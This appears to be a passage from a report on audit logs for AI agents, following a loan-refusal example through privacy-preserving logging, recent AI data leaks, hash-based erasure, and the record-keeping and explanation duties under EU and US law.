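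The estimate leaves out penalties and lost lawsuits, which depend on the law and the case, but a lender can still calculate a break-even point. Tier 2 costs about $90,000 a year more than Tier 1 here, so it would pay for itself if it prevented, on average, one $900,000 loss every ten years. Only losses that a written reason would have prevented count, and the lender may still lose a dispute if the reason is false or incomplete.

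## How can detailed records be kept without harming privacy?

Storing full traces costs the lender very little, so the main reason to keep less is privacy. The trace that would let the applicant prove the lender's mistake also contains many details of her finances and facts about people who never applied for a loan.

### What the loan record contains

A conventional database has fields for the facts its designers chose, whereas an agent's context contains whatever text was brought in for the task, often whole documents. Suppose the applicant has an irregular income, so the agent also fetches six months of her bank statements. The agent needs only the monthly totals, but the harness logs every line.

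| Kind of data | Example in the loan record | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Credit file, debts, two late payments | The applicant |
| Health | Monthly payments to a fertility clinic | The applicant |
| Third parties | Rent from a lodger, maintenance from a former husband | People who never dealt with the lender |
| Credentials | The key that opens the credit bureau's service, if it ends up in the logged arguments | The lender |
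| Inference | "Her income may fall next year because of a pregnancy" | The applicant |
| Staff instructions | A loan officer's typed note to the agent | The employee |

The model generated the sentence about the pregnancy, which was not in any database. The bank had the payments and the clinic had the medical file, but the sentence is a prediction that may be wrong. Tier 2 calls for this kind of text before every tool call. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of health data more than most other data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that such stricter rules can also cover sensitive facts that are only deducible from ordinary ones.

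Credentials are the easiest item to leave out. The harness can hold the bureau's key and attach it after the model requests the call, so the key doesn't enter the context or the log.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

Most of the known exposures required no skilled attack. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained over a million lines of logs with chat histories and secret keys, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server* reported that an unsecured server at Vyro AI, which makes chatbot and image apps, leaked 116 gigabytes of live logs, including users' prompts and the tokens that keep users logged in.

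The largest case came in October 2026, when researchers found an open storage area belonging to the AI platform 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, or 22.7 terabytes. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), and business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026). Nobody confirmed that criminals had copied any of the files.

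One leak can also lead to others. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had not enabled the database rule that limits what each user can see. Business Today (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz could retrieve the keys to agents' accounts and about 4,000 private conversations, some of which contained credentials for other companies' services.

Other systems had a login page or a privacy setting that let in too many people. Anyone with a Gmail account could open more than 50,000 children's chats with a toy made by Bondu, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes apps that people built with AI coding tools, some of which made every app public by default. One app exposed the full customer service conversations of a British cabinet supplier.

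Chat-sharing features also caused two privacy incidents. In July, International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026) reported that Claude chats shared through public links had turned up in search results with API keys and CVs in them. In October, researchers found over 6,800 share links from Meta's Muse assistant in public records of internet addresses, and Meta paused the sharing feature, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026).

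Nearly all of these cases involve chat products rather than audit stores, and outside researchers found many of them, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals read such records. They are still relevant to Tier 3, because an audit store gathers the same kind of text in one place and keeps it for years.

### Two million baited prompts

The security company Dragos has produced better evidence of actual theft. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos planted trackable secrets in about two million prompts. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt carried its own secret, such as a unique web link or a working key to an empty cloud account. Each secret appeared in only one request, so anyone who used it must have got it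 from that request.

Attackers were stealing prompts at three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. At one provider, the attackers took every request sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore concludes that the attackers copied requests as they arrived. If so, no promise about storage could have protected those requests. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had been sent with a zero-retention setting.

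Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked zero retention or no data collection. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy.

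A prompt may pass through several companies before it reaches a model. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. McDaniel (2026) points out in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy setting bound only the first company on the route. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software that stops secrets from entering prompts, but the point still holds. After the study, OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its connections. OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems.

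Dragos has not named the three breached providers, so a lender can't tell whether its own provider was among them. But the lender can find out which companies handle its prompts and send them less data.

### What the GDPR requires

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. For the bank statements, the lender could have an ordinary program add up each month's income and give the model only the six totals. Details about the clinic, the lodger and the former husband would then never reach the provider or the log.

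How much data the lender needs to keep depends on the purpose. The chance that data might be useful some day does not justify keeping it. The lender can justify keeping the credit file and the model's summary to investigate complaints about refusals, since no one could trace the bankruptcy without them. But it could not then let its marketing department search the same records for people to sell insurance to.

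Storage limitation lets the lender keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR's rule on protection by design also requires the lender to build such limits into the system from the start. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, stresses in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that measures must be effective and that generic measures that merely document compliance are not enough.

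The right to erasure lets people demand deletion in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or never had a lawful reason to hold them. The main exceptions here cover data needed to comply with a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. If the refused applicant asked for erasure after a month, the lender could probably keep the credit file, the summary, the score and the refusal, because she might still sue. The lender would find it much harder to justify keeping the lodger's name. Once the legal duty has ended and the time for a claim has run out, the lender can no longer rely on these exceptions.

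The trace is the applicant's best evidence, so erasing it can also hurt her. If she needs the data for a legal claim, the GDPR lets her require the lender to keep data it would otherwise delete, without using it for anything else.

### Erasing content without breaking the chain

A hash chain makes any later change to a record visible, including its deletion. If the lender had put the full credit file into the chain at step 2 and then deleted it, an auditor could no longer check that record or tell whether the deletion was lawful or a cover-up.

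The lender can avoid this by following Sharif's draft, which keeps only the credit file's fingerprint in the chain and stores the file separately. When the lender deletes the file, every fingerprint in the chain still matches. The lender then adds an entry stating what it deleted, when, under which rule and with whose approval.

A fingerprint can still give away short or predictable content. If the lender stored the fingerprint of a credit score between 0 and 999, anyone could compute all thousand possible fingerprints and see which one matched. The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the lender joins to the content before hashing:

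f = SHA-256(s ‖ m)

Here m is the content, s is the salt and f is the fingerprint that goes into the log. The lender keeps the salt with the content, outside the log. Anyone who has both can check them against f. Once the lender has deleted both, nobody can test a guess at the content, because a 256-bit salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

Every record needs its own salt. If the whole log shared one salt, identical files would have identical fingerprints, and erasing one person's data would mean destroying the salt used for everyone's records. Salts also protect neighbouring records in a Merkle tree. To prove that the applicant's refusal is in the tree, the lender may have to give her the fingerprint of the next record, which could belong to another customer. Without a salt, she could guess what that record says and check her guesses against the fingerprint.

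Deleting the content everywhere is harder than deleting it from one database, because copies survive in backups and on write-once storage. The lender can instead encrypt each person's content and salts under that person's own key. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once. For step 2, the result would look like this:

| Place | While the lender keeps the case | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
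| Log | Time, tool, run number, salted fingerprint | The same |
| Content store and backups | Encrypted credit file and salt | Unreadable text, until the lender overwrites it |
| Key store | The applicant's key | No key |
| Customer index | Her name next to the run number | No entry |
| Latest log entry | | Content of run 4417 erased, with date, rule and approver |

This works only if the lender destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups of the key store. It also doesn't help the lodger, whose name is encrypted under the applicant's key. To erase the lodger's data, the lender would have to decrypt the statements, remove the name and store a new version.

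Key destruction can also be used to destroy evidence. An employee trying to hide the invented bankruptcy could destroy the applicant's key and falsely record that she had asked for erasure. The lender should therefore require two people to approve each destruction, keep the applicant's original request, and block destruction while a complaint or lawsuit is open.

### Are encrypted or hashed data still personal data?

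The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats encrypted personal data and salted fingerprints (hashes) of personal data as personal data, so the GDPR still applies to both. It considers fingerprints made without a salt or secret key generally too weak to protect personal data on a public blockchain. The EDPB adopted its final blockchain guidelines on 7 July 2026, with very few changes from the April 2025 draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

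The EDPB says that once the organisation deletes the salt, the fingerprint should no longer be linkable to the original data, provided that the salt was well chosen and never leaked and that nobody has broken the algorithm. Destroying an encryption key gives weaker long-term protection, because the encrypted text still contains the data. Even encryption that is perfect today "will be overtaken by time" if the text stays on a blockchain forever. A lender that destroys keys should therefore also let old backups expire.

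The guidelines are less clear about what may go on a blockchain. In one passage, the EDPB recommends that organisations that must store personal data on a blockchain use only a proof that the data exist, such as a keyed fingerprint. In another, it advises against recording hashed personal data there at all, because people could not easily have the data corrected or erased. On a cautious reading, a lender should keep the fingerprint of one person's record in its own log and put only a combined fingerprint of many salted records on a public blockchain.

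Part of the guidelines does not cover a log that one company creates and controls, but the EDPB still expects the company to assess whether it needs such a log. The EDPB also does not accept technical impossibility as a reason for failing to delete data, and it recommends other tools to anyone who does not need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

Data protection law may apply differently to an outside witness than to the lender. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that data stripped of identifying details are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people. A timestamping service that receives only the log's latest fingerprint would probably be such a recipient, but the lender would not, because it can connect the fingerprint to the applicant.

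The applicant might also demand that the lender correct the false claim that she was once bankrupt. The log should still preserve the entry showing that the model wrote this at 10:02:17, because the entry accurately records what the model wrote, and deleting it would remove the proof of the model's mistake. The EDPB accepts that, in some cases, a later entry that cancels an earlier one can satisfy the right to correction. The lender could add an entry that marks the bankruptcy as false, and must also correct the claim in any other system the agent passed it to.

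### What each protection hides from an investigator

| Protection | A question it can leave unanswered |
|---|---|
| Redaction before logging | Did the agent read the right person's credit file? |
| Role-based access | For an engineer: did the same error affect other applicants? |
| Short retention for content | Did the bankruptcy come from the bureau or from the model? |
| Destroying one person's key | What did the model read and write in her case? |
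| Disclosure of selected fields | Did something in a hidden field cause the refusal? |

Redaction at capture means a program removes names, account numbers and similar details before the harness saves the text. If the bureau had sent the file of another woman with the same name, the trace would show blanks in place of both birth dates, hiding the mismatch. A better program uses a secret key to replace each value with a code, giving equal values the same code. An investigator could then see that the birth dates differed without learning either one.

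Automatic redaction is more reliable for account numbers, which follow a pattern, than for a sentence that hints at an illness. If it removes text from the log but not from the model's input, the lender can no longer re-run the decision exactly or test whether the missing text influenced it. Redacting the text before it reaches the model avoids this problem and also protects the data from leaks at the provider. But this may change the agent's decisions, so the lender should test the agent with redacted input as a new version.

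Under role-based access, the lender keeps everything but limits who can read it. FINOS asks for strict access controls with a separation of duties. The lender's engineers might see times, tools and errors but no content. A complaints officer could open one case at a time, and only two people acting together could search all refusals for invented bankruptcies. The lender can then still answer the question in the table, but it takes longer.

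Access rules offer no protection once an intruder controls the system that enforces them. SRLabs, a security research company, took over an AI agent platform and could read every conversation, uploaded file and usage log. Keeping the decryption keys in a separate system would have made the stored text harder to read.

The lender can also delete content sooner than metadata such as times, tool names and outcomes. For example, it could keep content for two years and metadata for six. In the third year, it could still show that the agent fetched a credit file at 10:02:14 and refused the application 12 seconds later, but not where the information about the bankruptcy came from. The metadata are also personal data as long as the run number can be traced to the applicant, so the lender must justify the longer period too.

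Before deleting the content, the lender can extract the facts it is most likely to need. A program could compare each summary with the credit file and store the result, such as "bankruptcies in file: 0, in summary: 1". This line would be enough to settle the question about the bankruptcy years later, with almost no harm to privacy. But this method works only for questions that somebody thought of in advance.

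Selective disclosure lets the lender show an outsider part of a record and prove that the part is genuine. The lender gives each field its own salt and fingerprint, and puts a fingerprint of the whole list into the log. To disclose two of the twelve fields in the refusal's entry, the lender hands over those two values with their salts, plus the other ten fingerprints, which reveal nothing about their fields. The auditor recomputes the two missing fingerprints, hashes the full list of twelve and compares the resulting fingerprint with the one in the log.

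A zero-knowledge proof goes further by proving a statement about a field without revealing the field's value. For instance, the lender could prove that a score fell in the middle band without disclosing that it was 612. The EDPB considers such techniques helpful but wants organisations to test them carefully and combine them with other safeguards.

Either technique works best on short, well-defined fields. A model's summary is a single block of text, so the lender has to disclose or withhold all of it unless the lender divides it in advance. The auditor should choose which fields to see. If the lender chose, it could disclose the middling score and the two late payments, prove both genuine, and leave out the bankruptcy.

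### Employees in the log

When the lender's staff use agents, the log records what they asked, when, and how many attempts they needed. It may also contain things they would not tell their manager, such as a request to reword an e-mail about sick leave. The lender could therefore use the log to monitor its staff, even though it introduced the log to monitor the agent.

Such records are easy to turn into performance data. The code review study *Who Approved This?* calculated reviewers' daily approvals from ordinary records, and a manager could use the same calculation to rank reviewers.

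Consent is a weak legal basis for this kind of logging. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an employee who fears for her job can't easily refuse. So employers usually have to show that they have a legitimate interest in the records and that the employees' interests do not outweigh it. National law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

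Advance notice of monitoring is important. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages to his fiancée and brother on an account meant for customers. The employer had banned private use, but the European Court of Human Rights still ruled in the engineer's favour, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

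An auditor has to know on whose authority the agent acted, so the lender cannot leave employees out of the log. It can, however, replace each name with a code and have someone outside the employee's chain of command hold the list that links codes to names. That person would look up a name only for a specific incident. Once the lender deletes the list, it can no longer find out who gave an instruction, so it should keep the list for as long as it keeps the coded records.

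The conflict is sharpest for employees who approve the agent's refusals. If one of them approved the applicant's refusal after three seconds, that would be strong evidence that nobody really checked it, but the lender can learn this only by timing its staff. A reasonable compromise would be to record the times, report them only for whole teams, and look at an individual's times only when a particular decision is disputed. The lender should tell employees this before it starts recording. Staff who believe that every prompt counts towards their appraisal may use AI tools outside the company's systems, which would leave the lender with no record of that work.

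## Which laws and rules call for which records?

Data-protection law limits how much data a lender may keep about an applicant. Other laws set minimum requirements for records, and a log that meets one may be useless for another. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Privacy and credit laws entitle a refused applicant to reasons, and some financial rules require firms to protect their records from alteration.

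### Is the loan agent a high-risk system?

The AI Act's logging duties cover only the systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a score meant to support a consumer credit decision. The loan agent obtains such a score and then decides the middle-band applications itself, so it is almost certainly high-risk.

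By the Commission's examples, an agent that helps people fill in the application form, handles complaints about refusals or values collateral is not high-risk, as long as it takes no part in assessing creditworthiness. The lender could therefore have to log the agent that refused an applicant but not the one that answers her complaint. Annex III also leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so an agent that blocks stolen bank cards would probably be exempt.

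Agents that only summarise are harder to classify. The Commission accepts that a tool which summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits can be exempt if the official must review the relevant information before deciding. A lender might argue the same for an agent that only summarises credit files for its loan officers. But the invented bankruptcy first appeared in a summary, and an officer who trusted that summary would have acted on the error. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, and a summary of someone's credit history, written to help judge whether they will repay, may well be profiling. A provider relying on the exemption must document its assessment beforehand, and national authorities can ask to see it.

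### Who has to keep the log?

The Act divides duties between the provider, which places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a lender buys a finished loan agent, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds its own agent is both. A lender can also become a provider unintentionally by using a general-purpose agent for credit decisions. The company that runs the underlying language model does not become the provider of the loan system just because the system uses its model.

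Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can log events. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires the provider to keep the logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out a matching duty for the deployer. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

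Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. If a vendor hosts the loan agent and stores its traces, the lender may comply with Article 26 while holding almost no logs itself. It would then depend on the vendor's logs to investigate the applicant's complaint. FINOS recommends designing the audit trail so that the deployer can get the records it needs, and a lender should write that access into its contract with the vendor.

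The six-month minimum is short for a lender. It would not have covered the roughly seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident, and it doesn't depend on how long an applicant has to complain or sue.

Banks and other institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires of them. Article 26 specifies no number of years for these institutions and does not expressly exempt them from the six-month minimum. For a non-bank lender outside those rules, only the general provision applies.

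Deployers also have to monitor the system. If the lender has reason to think its agent puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the agent. At Tier 0, the lender would rarely learn of such a risk.

### When do these duties begin?

The logging duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, set these dates. It took effect on 27 July, before the original start date of 2 August 2026, which many guides still give.

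According to its preamble, the delay happened because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late. The logging duty itself did not change. *Article 12*, an annotated copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has the same wording with the new dates.

If the lender puts its agent into service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies only once the agent's design changes significantly after that date. For products sold in many copies, the date of the first copy counts, so a vendor can keep selling an unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

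An agent is unlikely to benefit from this for long, because the lender will rewrite the agent's prompts and add tools, and the model provider will eventually withdraw the model. The amendment does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change in design, but a lender would be taking a considerable risk by assuming that it doesn't. Building the log now is easier than adding it to a running system in a hurry.

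The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office require a company under its supervision to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power resembles the preservation order against OpenAI. The power mainly concerns systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Most lenders will answer to national authorities instead.

### The logging standards

Article 12 is only a few sentences long, and standards are meant to supply the detail. If a company follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised under the Act, it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

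The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. It is designed for use alongside a risk management system, so a company has to identify its risks before deciding which events to record. The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into use in any sector.

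Neither standard was final in June, when Smith (2026) reviewed them in *Two standards, one architecture*. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and the European standard had only just gone out for comment. The European standards bodies' catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for the European standard (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*) and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC (2025). If both dates hold, providers will have about six months between the finished standards and the legal deadline. A lender that starts now should keep its field names easy to change.

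### Does Article 12 require Tier 3?

FINOS states that Tier 3 directly satisfies the AI Act's basic logging requirement and Tiers 0 and 1 do not meet the threshold for high-risk systems. It does not address Tier 2 or explain what Tier 1 lacks.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and letting the deployer monitor it in operation. The text does not mention the model's reasoning, explanations, hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses.

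The legislators listed specific log fields where they wanted them. They did this for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, but not for credit systems. The log of a remote identification system must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

The table compares Article 12 with the Tier 1 trace of the declined loan.

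| What the logged events must help with | What a good Tier 1 log would contain |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | The credit file and the model's summary, which together reveal the invented bankruptcy |
| Identifying substantial modifications | The version of the model, the prompt and the lending policy for each run |
| The provider's monitoring after release | The outcome of every application, so that a rise in refusals shows up |
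| The deployer's monitoring in operation | Errors, blocked calls, and each approval or change by an employee |

FINOS is right about Tier 0, whose basic security log shows nothing about how the agent handled applications.

Its conclusion about Tier 1 is much harder to defend. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, lists an ordinary log of a model's runs, with some accompanying data, as suitable for all three purposes. Engineers can use such a log to find the inputs that caused bad behaviour, detect gradual changes in performance and monitor the system in operation, all without an explanation from the model.

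FINOS argues for more protection because logs that only the operator can produce or vouch for "satisfy the form of Article 12 record-keeping but weaken its purpose". This concedes that such logs meet the legal requirement. To argue that they weaken its purpose, FINOS relies on ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary management standard, and on the deployer's duty to monitor. But Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, not to keep records that an outsider can verify. Independent checks would serve the applicant well, but Article 12 does not require them.

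If Article 12 required Tier 3, FINOS's own rule on hidden reasoning would make many leading closed models unusable for any high-risk purpose in the EU. Nothing in Article 12 suggests legislators intended this.

Tier 3 does not guarantee compliance either. FINOS's detailed guidance covers the customer, the business rules, the risks and the market conditions, but it does not list the version of the model or the prompt as something to record. A lender could follow it closely, add a hash chain, and still be unable to tell from its log when the agent changed.

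A good Tier 1 log, such as the trace of the declined loan, therefore probably satisfies Article 12. The same trace may not if it is recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out the content, because it would then do little to identify the risk that the model invents facts. A log that kept only 1% of runs would have a similar problem. No authority can have enforced Article 12 against a lender yet, so this is only an interpretation of the text, and the final standards may require more.

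### Health records in the United States

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has long required hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. They must also review these records regularly and protect the health information itself from improper alteration or destruction.

The rule was written for people who open patient files, but an agent's reading of those files is also activity in the same system. The rule does not prescribe fields, but a hospital would need to record which patient's file the agent opened, when, and under whose authority. It would not have to record the agent's reasons for opening the file. A Tier 0 security log that recorded only refused access would fall short, because the hospital must also be able to examine access that the system allowed.

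HIPAA requires covered organisations to keep their security policies for six years, along with the written records it requires of actions and assessments. It sets no separate retention period for raw system logs. Many hospitals keep logs for six years too, which is the cautious choice.

In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter version of the Security Rule, with more detailed requirements for audit trails and system logs. The proposal is not binding until the department adopts it as a final rule, so vendors who present its contents as existing law are mistaken.

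### Reasons under EU law

The applicant's strongest right to an explanation in the EU comes from the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the applicant explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

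These rules can still apply to a lender when an employee reviews the agent's decisions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The rules would therefore probably still apply if the employee approves whatever the agent recommends.

The same court interpreted "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

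This rules out sending the applicant her trace, which could run to tens of thousands of words. Relying on a stated reason is also risky, because the court asked for the principles *actually* applied and a Tier 2 entry may omit them.

The court suggested a better way, saying it may be enough to tell the applicant to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The lender can find this out by running a counterfactual test on its Tier 1 records, as long as the model is still available. It could then tell her, "Without the bankruptcy, the agent would probably have approved your application," which is short and gives her something she could act on at once. The lender normally has one month to answer such a request, so it should have the test ready before anyone asks.

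If the lender believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to submit the information to the data protection authority or the court instead of simply withholding it. The authority or court then weighs the trade secret against the right to an explanation. A lender that buys its scoring tool should make sure that its contract with the supplier allows this disclosure.

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive also lets a person whose creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing ask for a clear explanation, express her view and request a review of the decision. National laws implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The word "involves" is broader than the GDPR's "solely", so the right covers her even if an employee made the final decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must also tell her that it used automated processing.

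The GDPR may change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, along with the changes to the AI Act, but negotiations were still going on in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Is the AI Act's right to an explanation in force?

The AI Act gives people a separate right, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, to demand an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies whether or not a human was involved.

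The start date of this right is unclear. Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025) that it would apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case also reads the delay as limited to Chapter III. On that reading, the applicant already has the right.

There are two arguments against it. First, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so until December 2027 there is arguably no high-risk system for Article 86 to refer to. Second, the concession for existing systems covers the whole Act, not just the logging duties. Read literally, it would exempt an agent already in service until someone significantly changes its design after that date. The second argument seems stronger because it rests on the amendment's wording, but a court might hesitate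 to read a transitional rule so broadly.

The dispute matters less for a refused loan, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the consumer credit rules already provide most of it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, the applicant would need to learn about the bankruptcy, since she can't dispute a fact that nobody has told her about.

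### Reasons under US law

US law is more specific. Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on credit discrimination, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. It is not enough to say that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards.

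The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but the lender may not leave out a principal one. If a score falls in a "gray band" and the lender then refuses the applicant after a further judgement, as in the loan example, the commentary requires reasons from both the score and the judgement.

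The notice for the declined loan would have to draw on the factors that lowered the score to 612 and those that led the model to refuse. The invented bankruptcy affected both. The regulation's sample form already lists "bankruptcy" as a reason, and if the lender named it, the applicant would see the mistake when she read the letter.

Letting software fill in the notice from the agent's stated reasons is risky. A notice based on the sample Tier 2 entry would look ordinary but omit a principal reason, the bankruptcy. Regulation B excuses some unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical errors if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A language model's invention probably doesn't count as such an error. Even if it does, a lender that had never compared summaries with credit files would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

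The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B for most lenders, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender is not excused from the duty because its algorithm is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the closest item from the sample form if that item isn't the actual reason. New leadership at the bureau can withdraw a circular more easily than a regulation, but the duty doesn't depend on these two because the commentary already requires accuracy.

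A separate law on credit reports gives the applicant another way to find the error. If the lender based its refusal even partly on a credit bureau's file, it must name the bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the file within 60 days. She would find two late payments in it and no bankruptcy, so if the notice had mentioned a bankruptcy, she could prove the mistake without seeing the lender's logs.

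Regulation B also requires a lender to keep the application, the notice, and any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application" for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This plainly covers the credit file. On a natural reading, it also covers the model's summary, because the scoring tool and the final decision both relied on it. A US lender that ran its loan agent at Tier 0 and deleted the summary would therefore risk breaching the regulation, even if no AI-specific rule applied.

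The 25-month retention period is too short to protect the lender, because an applicant generally has five years to sue for credit discrimination. A lender that deletes everything after 25 months could face a lawsuit with no evidence of what its agent read. The lender must keep the records longer if it learns of an investigation or a lawsuit.

### Storage protected from alteration

The best-known US rule on protected records is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4. It covers broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or for themselves, so it does not apply to an ordinary consumer lender. For decades it required electronic records to be kept in a format that could not be rewritten or erased. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms have been able to choose between that format and an audit trail from which the original record can be recreated if it is changed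 or deleted.

| | Write-once storage | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone change a record? | No, until the retention period ends | Yes, but the system keeps the original recoverable |
| What the system must keep | The record itself | Every change and deletion, its time and, where applicable, who made it |
| Main weakness | Errors and excess personal data stay in place | The firm runs the system that records the changes |

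Under either option, the system must automatically verify that the firm's process for storing records is complete and accurate. This requirement comes closer to addressing missing records than anything in the AI Act. Retention periods depend on the type of record. Many records must be kept for three or six years and be easy to access for the first two years.

The rule does not require a hash chain or an outside witness, so the audit trail is tamper-evident only to someone who trusts the system that keeps it. A broker-dealer could comply fully and still be unable to prove to a sceptical customer that its log is genuine.

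The rule also applies only to certain records, not to everything an agent produces. If an agent e-mails a client about a trade, the firm must preserve the e-mail because it is a business communication. The reasoning text the model generated beforehand is not obviously on the SEC's list. A firm that chooses to keep this text should decide in advance whether to put it in write-once storage, because the firm could not delete it from there later.

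EU banks have a more general duty under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most of the financial sector since January 2025. Detailed rules under the Act require firms to protect their logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access, and to detect failures of the logging system. Firms can choose the method. Strict access controls and write-once storage would probably be enough, and a hash chain with outside anchoring would go further than the rules require.

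### Guidance for banks

For 15 years, the main US text on the use of models in banking was SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter. It called for banks to validate their models and document them in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. It didn't call for a record of each decision, so a bank could follow it closely and still have no record of a declined loan.

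In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. If the lender in the loan example were a bank, the guidance would cover its conventional scoring tool but not the agent that acts on the score. The bank's other duties would still apply, including those under Regulation B, which covers a loan refusal regardless of the technology behind it.

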